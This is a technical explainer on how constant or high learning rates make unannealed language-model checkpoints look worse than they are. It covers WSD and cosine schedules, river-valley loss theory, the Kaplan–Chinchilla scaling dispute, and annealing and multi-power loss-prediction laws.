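# Reading language model checkpoints and loss curves before the learning rate has been lowered

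## Checkpoints, learning rates and why a mid-training score can mislead

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it over weeks or months by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A researcher can load a checkpoint from the middle of a run and measure its loss (its error in predicting text) and its exam scores, but these results usually understate what the run has achieved so far. Many developers hold the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, at a high value for most of training. A checkpoint saved while the rate is high has a higher loss, and often lower exam scores, than it would have after a little more training at a falling learning rate.

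### Loss, benchmarks and the learning rate

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model processes up to tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

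The loss L is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raising e to the power L gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, the same uncertainty as picking at random from 12 equally likely tokens. Two losses are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

Benchmarks measure something closer to what users care about than the loss does, but their scores fluctuate more. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that during NVIDIA's training of a 120-billion-parameter model, benchmark scores from checkpoints saved at a constant learning rate were noisy from step to step. Mid-run scores can therefore be too low on average, and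 any single score can also be off by chance.

Each training step computes, from a batch of text, a direction in which to move the weights, and then moves them:

new weights = old weights − η · (update direction)

Developers nearly always raise the learning rate, η, from near zero over a short warmup and lower it before training ends. The path in between, called the schedule, differs between projects.

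Until a few years ago the standard choice was the cosine schedule. After warmup the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to a floor, typically a tenth of the peak:

η(n) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πn/N))

where n is the current step and N the total number of steps. The awkward part is N, because the developer has to choose it before the run begins. With a floor of a tenth, the learning rate is still at about 69 per cent of its peak when 40 per cent of the run is done, and at 55 per cent of its peak halfway through. Only near the end does it get low. A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run has therefore had some of its cooldown (the lowering of the learning rate towards zero) but not most of it.

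The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule does not require the length of training to be set in advance. The learning rate rises during warmup, stays at its peak for as long as the developer likes, and then falls quickly in a cooldown. The fall can be linear, but another common shape multiplies the peak by 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the cooldown completed. With this shape, the learning rate has halved after a quarter of the cooldown.

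Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) give the practical case for WSD in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. They were training Japanese models on about 10.5 trillion tokens, their final budget might change, and they wanted to compare checkpoints at several token counts. Extending a cosine run means changing its schedule, and the learning rate has decayed by a different amount at each intermediate checkpoint. With WSD, they could keep the main run at a constant learning rate and, whenever they needed a finished model, make a copy and lower the learning rate only for that copy.

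Schedules of this kind are now common in the largest training runs. NVIDIA trained the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate only over the last 5 trillion. DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate only near the end. The constant stretch often lasts weeks or months, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). Every checkpoint from this stretch is unannealed, meaning that the developer saved it before any cooldown.

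### MiniCPM and the shape of the curve

The idea of a constant learning rate with a cooldown at the end is older than the name WSD. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) credits it to Zhai and colleagues (2022), who called the schedule trapezoidal. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) introduced the name WSD in *MiniCPM*, a project of Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest to build small models cheaply. They also gave the first close description of how the schedule affects a language model's loss.

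Hu and colleagues began by testing cosine learning rate schedules of various lengths on models of only 36 million parameters, trained for 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter. Loss was always lowest when the schedule was as long as the training run. Shorter schedules did worse, as did longer ones stopped early. The researchers guessed that a matched cosine schedule helps in two separate ways, by keeping the learning rate high for a long time and then by lowering it thoroughly, and that a schedule could do these in two distinct stages.

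With this schedule, the loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant and stays above that of a cosine run. Once the learning rate starts to drop, the loss falls steeply and ends level with the cosine run or below it. Hu and colleagues also went back to the checkpoint from just before the cooldown, trained for longer at the high learning rate, and then cooled down. The result again matched a cosine run of the new length. A cooldown lasting 10 per cent of the total tokens was enough for the best result, but 2.5 per cent was too short.

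In a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they also tracked the largest change in any single weight between checkpoints, and found that its size followed the learning rate. The weights therefore move much more during the long stretch when the loss hardly improves than during the short stretch when it improves fastest. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with a loss surface shaped like a river valley, where bouncing between the steep sides hides the weights' progress along the bottom.

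Other groups have since seen loss curves of the same shape. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens under cosine, linear and WSD schedules. The WSD run had a higher loss than the other two throughout its constant phase, but its loss fell quickly during the cooldown, and all three runs finished with essentially the same loss and similar benchmark scores.

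Benchmark scores often make the same late jump. Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate on three copies of their 8-billion-parameter model, timed to finish at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly in each copy soon after the learning rate began to fall. This evidence is fairly clean because all three copies come from a phase of training with one fixed mix of data.

Many published jumps in scores don't isolate the effect of lowering the learning rate, because developers often save their best data for the cooldown. Hu and colleagues did this with the full MiniCPM models, and they measured the effect of the data separately. From the same 2.4-billion-parameter checkpoint, they ran one cooldown on ordinary pretraining text and another with high-quality and instruction-style data mixed in, then gave both the same amount of fine-tuning. The added data raised MMLU from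 44.6 to 50.9 and GSM8K from 27.7 to 42.3. NVIDIA also changed its data mix at about the point where the cooldown of its largest model began. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil model whose developers lowered the learning rate, changed the data mix and doubled the context length (the number of tokens the model processes as one sequence) at the same time, and it states that the loss curve cannot separate the three effects. Anyone who attributes the whole late jump in a released model's scores to the lower learning rate will overestimate its effect, sometimes by a lot.

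Scores can also jump while the learning rate is constant. Li and colleagues' 1.9-billion-parameter model scored around 26 on MMLU for its first trillion tokens, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Over the next 0.2 trillion tokens, its score rose to about 33, although the learning rate and data mix hadn't changed. They have no explanation for the rise. Checkpoints taken before the learning rate is lowered can therefore show real progress.

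### Three readings of the same moment

The question "How good is the model at 400 billion tokens?" has at least three meanings, and much of the confusion about mid-training scores comes from answering it in one sense when it was asked in another. A hypothetical training run shows the difference.

Suppose a developer training at a constant learning rate has saved a checkpoint at 400 billion tokens. Testing that checkpoint directly gives the raw reading. The developer can also make a cooled branch, a side run that starts from the checkpoint and lowers the learning rate to zero over, say, 40 billion more tokens. Testing the model at the end of that branch gives the cooled reading. A third option is to train a new model from scratch on a schedule designed to end at 400 billion tokens.

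| What the developer tests | Tokens seen | Loss | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The checkpoint as saved (raw reading) | 400 billion | 2.50 | 45% |
| The end of a cooled branch (cooled reading) | 440 billion | 2.40 | 50% |
| A separate run planned to end there | 400 billion | 2.41 | 50% |

The cooldown gap, the difference between the cooled and the raw reading, is 0.10 in loss and 5 points on the benchmark. If the main run, still at its high learning rate, reaches a loss of 2.49 at 440 billion tokens, then 0.01 of the gap in loss comes from the additional 40 billion tokens of training and 0.09 from cooling. That 0.09 is large compared with the main run's rate of improvement. At 0.01 per 40 billion tokens, the main run would need 400 billion tokens from the start of the branch to reach the 2.40 that the branch reached in 40 billion, and more if progress slows, as it normally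 does.

Experiments so far suggest that the close agreement in this example between the cooled branch and the planned run is realistic. With a 210-million-parameter model, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports an almost perfect match, at several training lengths, between the best cosine run and the best run with a constant learning rate and a cooldown. With a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark scores were 46.26 for cosine and 46.23 for the cooled alternative. The paper's test at 8 billion parameters also matched, but it covered only 12 billion tokens, far fewer than a real run of that size. The agreement depends on a long enough cooldown, as the 2.5 per cent result in MiniCPM shows.

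A branch cooled down from the main run should score close to a run planned from the start to end at the same token count. If the planned run also uses WSD, with the same settings and data, it is the same as the main run until its cooldown begins. Cooling down a branch from 360 billion to 400 billion tokens is then the same procedure as a planned 400-billion-token run that cools down over its last 40 billion. The procedures differ if the planned run would have used a cosine schedule, a different peak learning rate or batch size, or special data at the end.

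Cosine runs have the same problem, but it is harder to see because the loss curve has no sudden drop late in training. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, reports runs that followed a cosine schedule over 3.2 billion tokens, and notes that the loss at 0.4 billion tokens differs from what a run ending there would have produced. An eighth of the way through a cosine schedule, the learning rate is still above 95 per cent of its peak. *ZEMA* adds that comparing the new algorithm with its rival at the same checkpoint is still fair, because both follow the same schedule. That is reasonable if lowering the learning rate would reduce both losses by about the same amount. If it would reduce one more than the other, the algorithms' order at 0.4 billion tokens could differ from their order at the end.

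Loss and benchmark scores need not move together either. In the billion-parameter experiment, some benchmark scores rose when the cooldown began and others did not, and the researchers left the reason open. Ending the cosine schedule at zero instead of a tenth of the peak learning rate slightly lowered the average score, from 46.26 to 45.88, although a lower final learning rate had helped in the same paper's experiments on loss. A correction worked out for the loss therefore does not carry over to benchmark scores.

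How much this matters depends on who is reading the checkpoint. A developer who knows the schedule can expect the late drop in loss and wait for it. An outsider may have only a checkpoint from before the cooldown, such as the one Li and colleagues released so that others could study how training unfolds. A researcher dating the first appearance of an ability, a safety team testing a model halfway through its run, and a regulator comparing published losses all need to know how far, and on which measures, results before the cooldown differ from those after it and from those of the planned run. They also need to know whether the difference would change their conclusions.

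## What theory says a high learning rate hides

In the river-valley picture of Wen and colleagues, the loss is the height of a landscape where each location is a possible setting of the model's weights. The landscape is a long valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along its floor. Training moves the weights downstream, but each step also depends on a random batch of text, so the weights keep bouncing up the sides of the valley. A higher learning rate makes them bounce higher.

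The loss at any moment then has two parts. The river component is the loss on the valley floor, level with where the weights are. The hill component is the extra loss from being some way up the side. After k steps with learning rates η₁, η₂, …, η_k,

loss ≈ R(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_k) + c · η_k

where R is the height of the river, which falls the further the weights have travelled, and c is a constant that depends on the noise. The river component depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far, because each step moves the weights downstream by the learning rate times the local slope. Ten steps at 0.1 carry them about as far as fifty steps at 0.02. The hill component depends only on the learning rate now. Wen and colleagues prove one theorem of this form for a constant learning rate and another for a cooldown, where the hill term is an upper limit.

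### Where the hill term comes from

A single steep direction is enough to derive the hill term. Let y be the distance from the valley floor and let the extra loss be γy²/2, where γ is the curvature, or how sharply the side rises. The gradient (the slope of the loss) is γy, and the random batch adds noise g with mean zero and variance σ². One training step gives

new y = (1 − ηγ) · y − η · g

The step shrinks the old distance and adds a fresh random kick. If v is the average of y², then

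new v = (1 − ηγ)² · v + η²σ²

The shrinking and the kicks balance when v stops changing, at v = ησ² / (γ(2 − ηγ)). The average extra loss is γv/2, so

hill loss in one direction = ησ² / (2(2 − ηγ)) ≈ ησ²/4

The approximation holds when ηγ is well below 2. The extra loss then hardly depends on curvature, because on a steeper side the weights stay closer to the floor, but the same distance adds more loss. As ηγ gets close to 2, each step carries the weights past the floor to nearly the same distance on the other side, and the extra loss grows very fast. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives the same result for a quadratic surface and a more general bound for smooth surfaces of any shape. That bound also has a part that vanishes with more training and a part, proportional to the learning rate, that doesn't.

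In their theorem, Wen and colleagues give the hill term as (d − 1)ησ²/2 for a model with d weights, and so d − 1 steep directions. This is twice what the derivation above gives, because a step in their proof omits the factor of one half in the quadratic loss. For reading a loss curve, the linear dependence on η is useful, but the constant matters little because few readers know the noise level of someone else's training run.

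Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, derived ησ²/4 independently. They also worked out the case where the optimiser uses only the sign of the gradient, which is closer to Adam, the method most language model developers use. The hill term is again proportional to η. They then checked this on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, by training it for 9,000 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, and cooling it over 1,000 more to a range of final learning rates. Except at the lowest final rates, the validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) followed a straight line:

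final loss ≈ 3.145 + 110 · (final learning rate)

If the line holds all the way up to the peak rate, the hill component there is about 0.066. The line failed at low rates. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005, and cooling further in the same 1,000 steps made it slightly worse. Liu and colleagues at MIT attribute this to the learning rate falling too fast for the weights to settle. The loss after cooling therefore depends on how the developer lowered the rate.

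### Two runs whose ranking reverses

Suppose two runs start at the same point on the valley floor, where the loss is L0. The valley has 100 steep directions, each with γ = 1 and σ = 1. The squared gradient along the river is 0.01, so each step lowers the river component by 0.01 times the learning rate η. Both runs last 1,000 steps, one at η = 0.1 and the other at η = 0.02.

| After 1,000 steps | η = 0.1 | η = 0.02 |
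| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of learning rates | 100 | 20 |
| River component | L0 − 1.0 | L0 − 0.2 |
| Hill component | 2.63 | 0.51 |
| Raw loss | L0 + 1.63 | L0 + 0.31 |
| Loss after 100 more steps of the fastest cooldown | L0 − 0.60 | L0 + 0.04 |

The run at the low learning rate is ahead by 1.32 on raw loss but behind by 0.8 on the river component. Training looks as if it has made the high-rate run worse, since that run's raw loss is well above L0. If both runs continued unchanged, their raw loss curves would not cross until about step 2,660, and anyone who picked the run with the lower raw loss before then would pick the one that had learned less.

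The last row uses the cooldown that Wen and colleagues derive as the fastest possible for a quadratic direction. It halves the learning rate at once, then lowers it roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. The ranking reverses here too, so in this example a real cooldown of modest length is enough to show which run is ahead. Some of the hill component remains, though. In the faster run, it falls from 2.63 to 0.42 after 100 steps.

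### Levels, slopes and changes of setting

While the learning rate is constant, the level of a raw loss curve is too high, but its slope is about right. In the example, the raw curves fall by 0.001 and 0.0002 per step, exactly the speeds at which the two runs move down the river, so someone comparing slopes instead of levels would have picked the right run. The difference between two runs' raw losses is also reliable if they have the same learning rate, batch size and noise, because they then have the same hill component.

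This depends on the noise staying roughly the same. Liu and colleagues at MIT argue that a cooldown can remove about the same amount of loss however long the constant phase lasts, because curvature cancels out even as the valley changes shape downstream. Noise doesn't cancel out, so if batches give more consistent gradients as the model improves, the hill component shrinks during the constant phase and the raw slope overstates progress along the river.

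Changing the learning rate makes the comparison invalid. If the faster run in the example cuts its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 at step 1,000, its hill component falls by about 2.1 within roughly 100 steps, while its progress along the river slows to a fifth of what it was. The raw curve would show a sudden gain followed by a near-plateau. Both would be misleading, because the gain comes mostly from removing the bouncing and the plateau comes from taking smaller steps. A cosine schedule spreads these two effects over the whole run, so the slope of the raw curve mixes them.

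Batch size matters for the same reason. Averaging the gradient over more text reduces its noise, so the hill component depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this on models of 93 million and 170 million parameters in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026). Dividing the learning rate by 16 in a single step gave nearly the same validation loss curve as multiplying the batch size by 16 at the same point, wherever in training they made the change. Dividing the rate by four while also multiplying the batch size by four gave the same curve again, but dividing the rate by four alone did not.

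The river term is consistent with this if we count progress in tokens. A batch 16 times larger takes a sixteenth as many steps to cover the same amount of text, so the weights travel a sixteenth as far per token, as they would with a learning rate 16 times smaller. A mid-run increase in batch size can therefore look like a partial cooldown in a published loss curve. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers of several large models have raised the batch size in stages.

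Another of their experiments is relevant to whether past noise has a lasting effect on the loss. They kept the learning rate fixed and raised the batch size at different points in different runs. All the runs with the same final batch size ended up on the same loss curve when compared at the same number of steps. Zhou and colleagues say their theory cannot fully explain this. The river and hill split predicts it, because all the runs have the same sum of learning rates and the hill component depends only on the current batch size.

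A cooldown also moves the weights downstream, because the learning rate takes time to reach zero. The learning rates in a linear cooldown add up to half of what the same number of steps would give at the peak rate, and those in a 1 − √x cooldown add up to a third. In the earlier example of a branch cooled over 40 billion tokens, the downstream movement in a linear cooldown would, on this theory, lower the loss by about half of the 0.01 that the main run gained over those tokens. As an estimate of the river component at the checkpoint, the cooled loss is therefore slightly too low because of the extra distance, and too high to the extent that some of the hill remains.

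Wen and colleagues made practical use of this extra progress by continuing training from the cooled model, rather than from the checkpoint before the cooldown, and raising the learning rate straight back to its peak. For models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, with total compute held equal, this did slightly better than ordinary WSD in every comparison except an early stopping point of the smallest model. If the cooldown had only removed bouncing, the cooled model would have had no extra progress to keep when the learning rate rose again.

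### Looking for the valley in real models

None of this shows that real language models have such a landscape. Wen and colleagues looked for it by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text at a constant learning rate and saving checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. They blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss fell towards the middle and then rose, as it would along a line across a valley. They then went back to the 20-billion-token checkpoint, lowered the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens, and blended the checkpoints from the start and end of that cooldown. The loss fell smoothly from the starting checkpoint to the final one.

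The derivation above explains the dip. If the bounces in the two checkpoints are independent, an even blend of their weights has half the average squared distance from the floor, and so half the hill component. The experiment is a good check on the claim that bouncing raises a raw checkpoint's loss, but it is weaker evidence for the river, since it examines one small model along two straight lines through a 124-million-dimensional space. Other evidence comes from Dremov and colleagues, whose work visualises a river valley during a cooldown, according to Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*.

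Why would the loss have this shape? Wen and colleagues suggest that it comes from differences in how predictable text is. Some next tokens are nearly certain, such as the end of a well-known fact. Others are open, such as the word after "I am". To study the difference they invented a toy language of cities and residents' names, in which each city has its own distribution of names and the model has to predict a name from a city. They proved that the total curvature of a city's part of the loss, at its lowest point, equals

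U = 1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the names. If 99 per cent of residents share one name and the rest share another, U is about 0.02. If ten names are equally common, U is 0.9, or 45 times as large. Near-certain cities therefore form the flat river and uncertain cities form the steep sides.

Curvature almost cancels out of the hill term, so it cannot fully explain why uncertain cities carry more of the extra loss. These cities also have noisier gradients. In this toy model, the variance of the gradient from one example, summed over the names, is also U when the predictions are right, because examples from a city with varied names push the weights in more varied directions than examples from a city where nearly everyone is called Ken.

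Wen and colleagues then wrote the same data out as sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them, once with a constant learning rate and once with a cooldown. The data covered 1,800 near-certain cities and 1,800 uncertain ones. Cooling lowered the loss more for cities with more varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.388 between the improvement and a city's uncertainty. Compared with the constant rate, the cooldown gave a lower overall loss but a slightly higher loss for the near-certain cities.

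A checkpoint taken before the learning rate is lowered may therefore hide some kinds of learning more than others. It may already predict near-certain facts about as well as it would afterward, while its probabilities for open-ended continuations are still rough. This is better treated as a hypothesis about pretraining than as a finding, because the correlation of 0.388 is moderate and comes from fine-tuning on artificial sentences.

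### How far to trust the picture

The theorems assume much simpler conditions than those of a real training run. For the noisy case, Wen and colleagues assume that the river is one-dimensional and perfectly straight, and that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every steep direction and absent along the river. They expect the results to extend to curved rivers and to rivers with many dimensions, but leave the proofs to later work. According to earlier studies they cite, gradient noise in language models has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large kicks are more common.

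The theorems also describe plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each step follows the current gradient. Adam rescales the gradient and adds momentum, a running average over recent steps. Lu and colleagues have extended part of the theory to momentum. They found that momentum lets training stay stable at a much higher learning rate but hardly changes the speed at a given rate when the river is flat and turns slowly. The sum of the learning rates should then still measure distance along the river. However, their analysis leaves out noise, so it explains little about the hill component, and it still assumes a one-dimensional river.

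*Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) shows that the linear hill term requires noise that persists at the bottom of the valley. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the gradient, plain gradient descent reaches the floor at a constant learning rate, and a cooldown gains nothing. Methods that use only the sign of the gradient still bounce in that case, but the extra loss is proportional to η² instead of η. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the noise shrank by a factor of more than 100 during training, and a cooldown made the final training loss worse for both plain gradient descent and Adam.

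Language model pretraining is probably closer to the case with persistent noise. No model can predict every next word in ordinary text, so individual batches keep pulling the weights in different directions however good the model gets. The digit classifier's gradients, by contrast, nearly vanished because it could fit its training examples almost perfectly. The straight line that Liu and colleagues at MIT measured in GPT-2 is also consistent with persistent noise. Singh and colleagues point out that theories with a fixed landscape and fixed noise, including their own, predict that the best cooldown takes up either none of the run or nearly all of it. In real pretraining, a cooldown of about 20 to 35 per cent of the run works well, so these theories must be missing something that changes during training.

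*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation that needs no valley. It takes a general limit on how far a convex loss can be from its minimum and calculates that limit step by step for the cosine and WSD schedules. Convex functions have no separate basins to get stuck in, but they may have sharp creases. The calculated curves closely resemble the measured loss of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop when the cooldown starts. The drop is clearest when the gradients do not shrink to zero. The shape of a WSD loss curve is therefore not enough to show that the river valley exists.

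The two explanations have mostly the same implications for reading a checkpoint. In both, a constant learning rate adds an excess to the loss that is proportional to the rate, and a cooldown reduces that excess. They differ on whether the excess stays constant. In the convex calculation it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the raw slope would slightly understate progress. Because that calculation gives a worst case rather than a forecast for a particular model, it is a reason for caution about slopes over very long runs, but it can't be used to correct them. Getting numbers for an actual run from either theory requires fitting a formula to the run's loss curve.

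Both theories are about loss averaged over text, but a benchmark score depends on a small number of tokens, often on whether the right answer gets a higher probability than three wrong ones. When the answers are near-certain facts, the toy language suggests that a cooldown might barely change the score or slightly lower it. How much benchmark scores rise after a cooldown has to be measured.

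## Estimating the cooled loss from the curve itself

Several groups have fitted formulas to recorded loss curves so that they can estimate the loss after a cooldown without running one. The best-known argument over mid-run losses predates these formulas and is about how large a language model should be.

### The dispute over Kaplan's mid-schedule losses

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that

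best model size ∝ C^a

where C is the compute spent on training and a is 0.73. Ten times the compute would then call for a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found an exponent close to 0.5, so that size and text should each grow about 3.2 times.

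Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used one cosine schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and had taken the losses for shorter runs from the middle of the curve. These losses were higher than a schedule matched to the length of the shorter run would have given. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less text look worse than it was, and so contributed to the advice to spend extra compute mostly on model size.

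Their experiments support the claim that the losses were too high. They kept the length of the run fixed and stretched the cosine schedule to as much as five times that length. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the run. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, also beat Gopher, a model four times larger trained with the same compute. This result confirmed the new advice about model size but didn't show that the schedule had caused the old advice.

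*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used more than 900 training runs to separate the causes of the discrepancies. It reproduced Kaplan's analysis on two datasets, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected it in stages.

| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
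| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also match the cosine decay to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Constant learning rate instead, with optimiser settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The exponent starts above Kaplan's published 0.73 because that figure includes an adjustment for batch size. Without the adjustment, Kaplan's exponent was 0.88. Matching the learning rate decay to the budget moved the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed a mismatch between the two as the cause of Kaplan's higher exponent. In the last row, the exponent is about 0.5 with no decay.

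The effect is probably so small because Kaplan's schedule was so long. At these budgets the optimal amount of training never exceeded 10 billion tokens, and by then a 131-billion-token cosine schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent. The competing models were therefore all almost equally uncooled. If every loss is too high by about the same amount, the model with the lowest loss is the same as it would be after cooling.

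Learning rate decay lowered the loss substantially, and Porian and colleagues found that the benefit grew with compute. Losses measured before decay can therefore be good enough for choosing between a larger model and more training text, but give a poor estimate of the loss the chosen model will reach after decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also assign the schedule a minor role. They attribute much of the gap to Kaplan leaving embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each token, out of the model's size, which distorts the count most for small models. When they applied Kaplan's analysis and way of counting to Hoffmann's fitted formula, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. In their own experiments, replacing each model's single run with several runs, each with a schedule matched to its length, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas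 Hoffmann and colleagues expected it to fall. Those models had at most 4.6 million parameters, so the experiments of Porian and colleagues, which roughly match Kaplan's in compute, are stronger evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to losses from early, non-converged training.

### The annealing law

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, set out to predict the loss at every step of a run, whatever its schedule. Their formula is

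L(s) = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_s

S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s, where m_i = λ · m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

S₁, the forward area, is the area under the learning rate curve up to step s, the same sum that measures distance along the river. S₂, the annealing area, grows when the learning rate falls. It is the sum over all steps of a quantity m, which increases with each cut in the learning rate and is multiplied by λ at every step. With λ = 0.999, a cut keeps lowering the loss for roughly 1,000 steps. The other constants come from fitting the formula to loss curves.

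Tissue and colleagues included the delay because, when they lowered the learning rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. They did not find the root cause. Changing one of the averaging settings in the Adam optimiser did not affect the delay.

For a 594-million-parameter model, they fitted the formula to one constant run and one cosine run, each 20,000 steps long with 4 million tokens per step:

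L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429 · S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 · S₂

Suppose a developer holds the learning rate at its peak of 0.0002 for 20,000 steps, then lowers it linearly to zero over 2,000 more. Before the cooldown, S₁ is 20,000 × 0.0002 = 4.0 and S₂ is zero. The cooldown adds half of 2,000 × 0.0002, or 0.2, to S₁, bringing it to 4.2. Each cooldown step cuts the rate by 0.0000001, so after j steps m is 0.0001 × (1 − 0.999^j). Summing m over the 2,000 steps gives an S₂ of about 0.114.

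| | S₁ | S₂ | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint at step 20,000 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.828 |
| Cooled branch at step 22,000 | 4.2 | 0.114 | 2.776 |
| Main run at step 22,000, still at the peak rate | 4.4 | 0 | 2.818 |

The predicted cooldown gap is 0.052, of which 0.047 comes from the annealing term and 0.005 from the extra distance. At the peak rate, the main run would need about 14,600 more steps to reach the loss that the branch reaches in 2,000.

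Using this fit, Tissue and colleagues predicted the full curves of 60,000-step runs on schedules they had not fitted, with a mean error of about 0.2 per cent. At a loss of 2.8, that is about 0.006, which is small compared with the gap. Their most demanding forecast, for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, used runs of 30,000 steps to predict the cooldown at the end of a 350,000-step WSD run on 1.4 trillion tokens. They also fitted the loss curve of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, but fitting a finished curve is much easier than forecasting one.

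The formula goes wrong if the learning rate reaches zero and stays there. The weights no longer move, so the loss can't change, but m has not yet decayed to zero and keeps lowering the predicted loss. In the example, another 1,000 steps at zero would lower it by a further 0.022. Tissue and colleagues knew of this flaw and tried a correction, but left it out because it hardly changed the fit.

### The multi-power law

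Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, made the delay depend on how much training follows each cut:

L(t) = L₀ + A · (S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B · Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) · G(η_k^(−γ) · S_k)

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)

Here S₁ is summed from the end of warmup, S_W is the sum of learning rates during warmup, and S_k is the sum from the cut at step k to the current step. G rises from 0 towards 1, so the loss reduction from each cut approaches B times the size of the cut, quickly at first and then more slowly. When the learning rate is zero, S_k stops growing, so the predicted loss stops falling, as it should.

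This form came from runs with a single large cut in the learning rate. After a cut from 0.0003 to 0.00009, the gain over an uncut run with the same sum of learning rates grew to about 0.09. The gain kept growing slowly for longer than the exponential curve implied by Tissue's formula would allow. Luo and colleagues also derived a similar law for noisy training on a quadratic surface, where a full cooldown can remove at most the hill component.

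To fit the law for a given model, they used three runs: a constant and a cosine run of 24,000 steps, and a 16,000-step run with one cut to 30 per cent of the peak rate. They then predicted WSD runs, runs with cuts of other sizes, and constant and cosine runs of 72,000 steps. The average absolute errors in loss were:

| Parameters | Tissue's law | Multi-power law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
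| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

Random seeds alone produced a spread of about 0.001. Either law is accurate enough to correct a cooldown gap of several hundredths.

The laws differ more when a researcher uses them to design a schedule. Luo and colleagues searched for the schedule with the lowest final loss under their law. The schedule they found holds the learning rate constant and then lowers it, much like WSD, although they had not fitted the law to any WSD runs. In real training, its loss was more than 0.02 lower than that of a cosine schedule. They also proved that the same search with Tissue's law leads to a degenerate schedule. Two formulas with similar errors on ordinary schedules can therefore give very different predictions for unusual ones.

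The multi-power law was less accurate at high peak learning rates, where the gap should in theory be largest. Luo and colleagues also report slight deviations on long runs. Their largest forecast was for a billion-parameter model trained on 144 billion tokens.

Such formulas have shown mixed accuracy in later tests. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used a formula related to Tissue's law on models of 50 million to 500 million parameters. The average error was 0.23 to 0.46 per cent when the formula was fitted to WSD runs and used to predict cosine curves, and 0.41 to 0.80 per cent in the reverse case. At a loss of 2.8, an error of 0.8 per cent is about 0.022, which is close to half the gap in the worked example. An average over the whole curve can also hide a larger error in the short cooldown, which is the part that matters most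 here.

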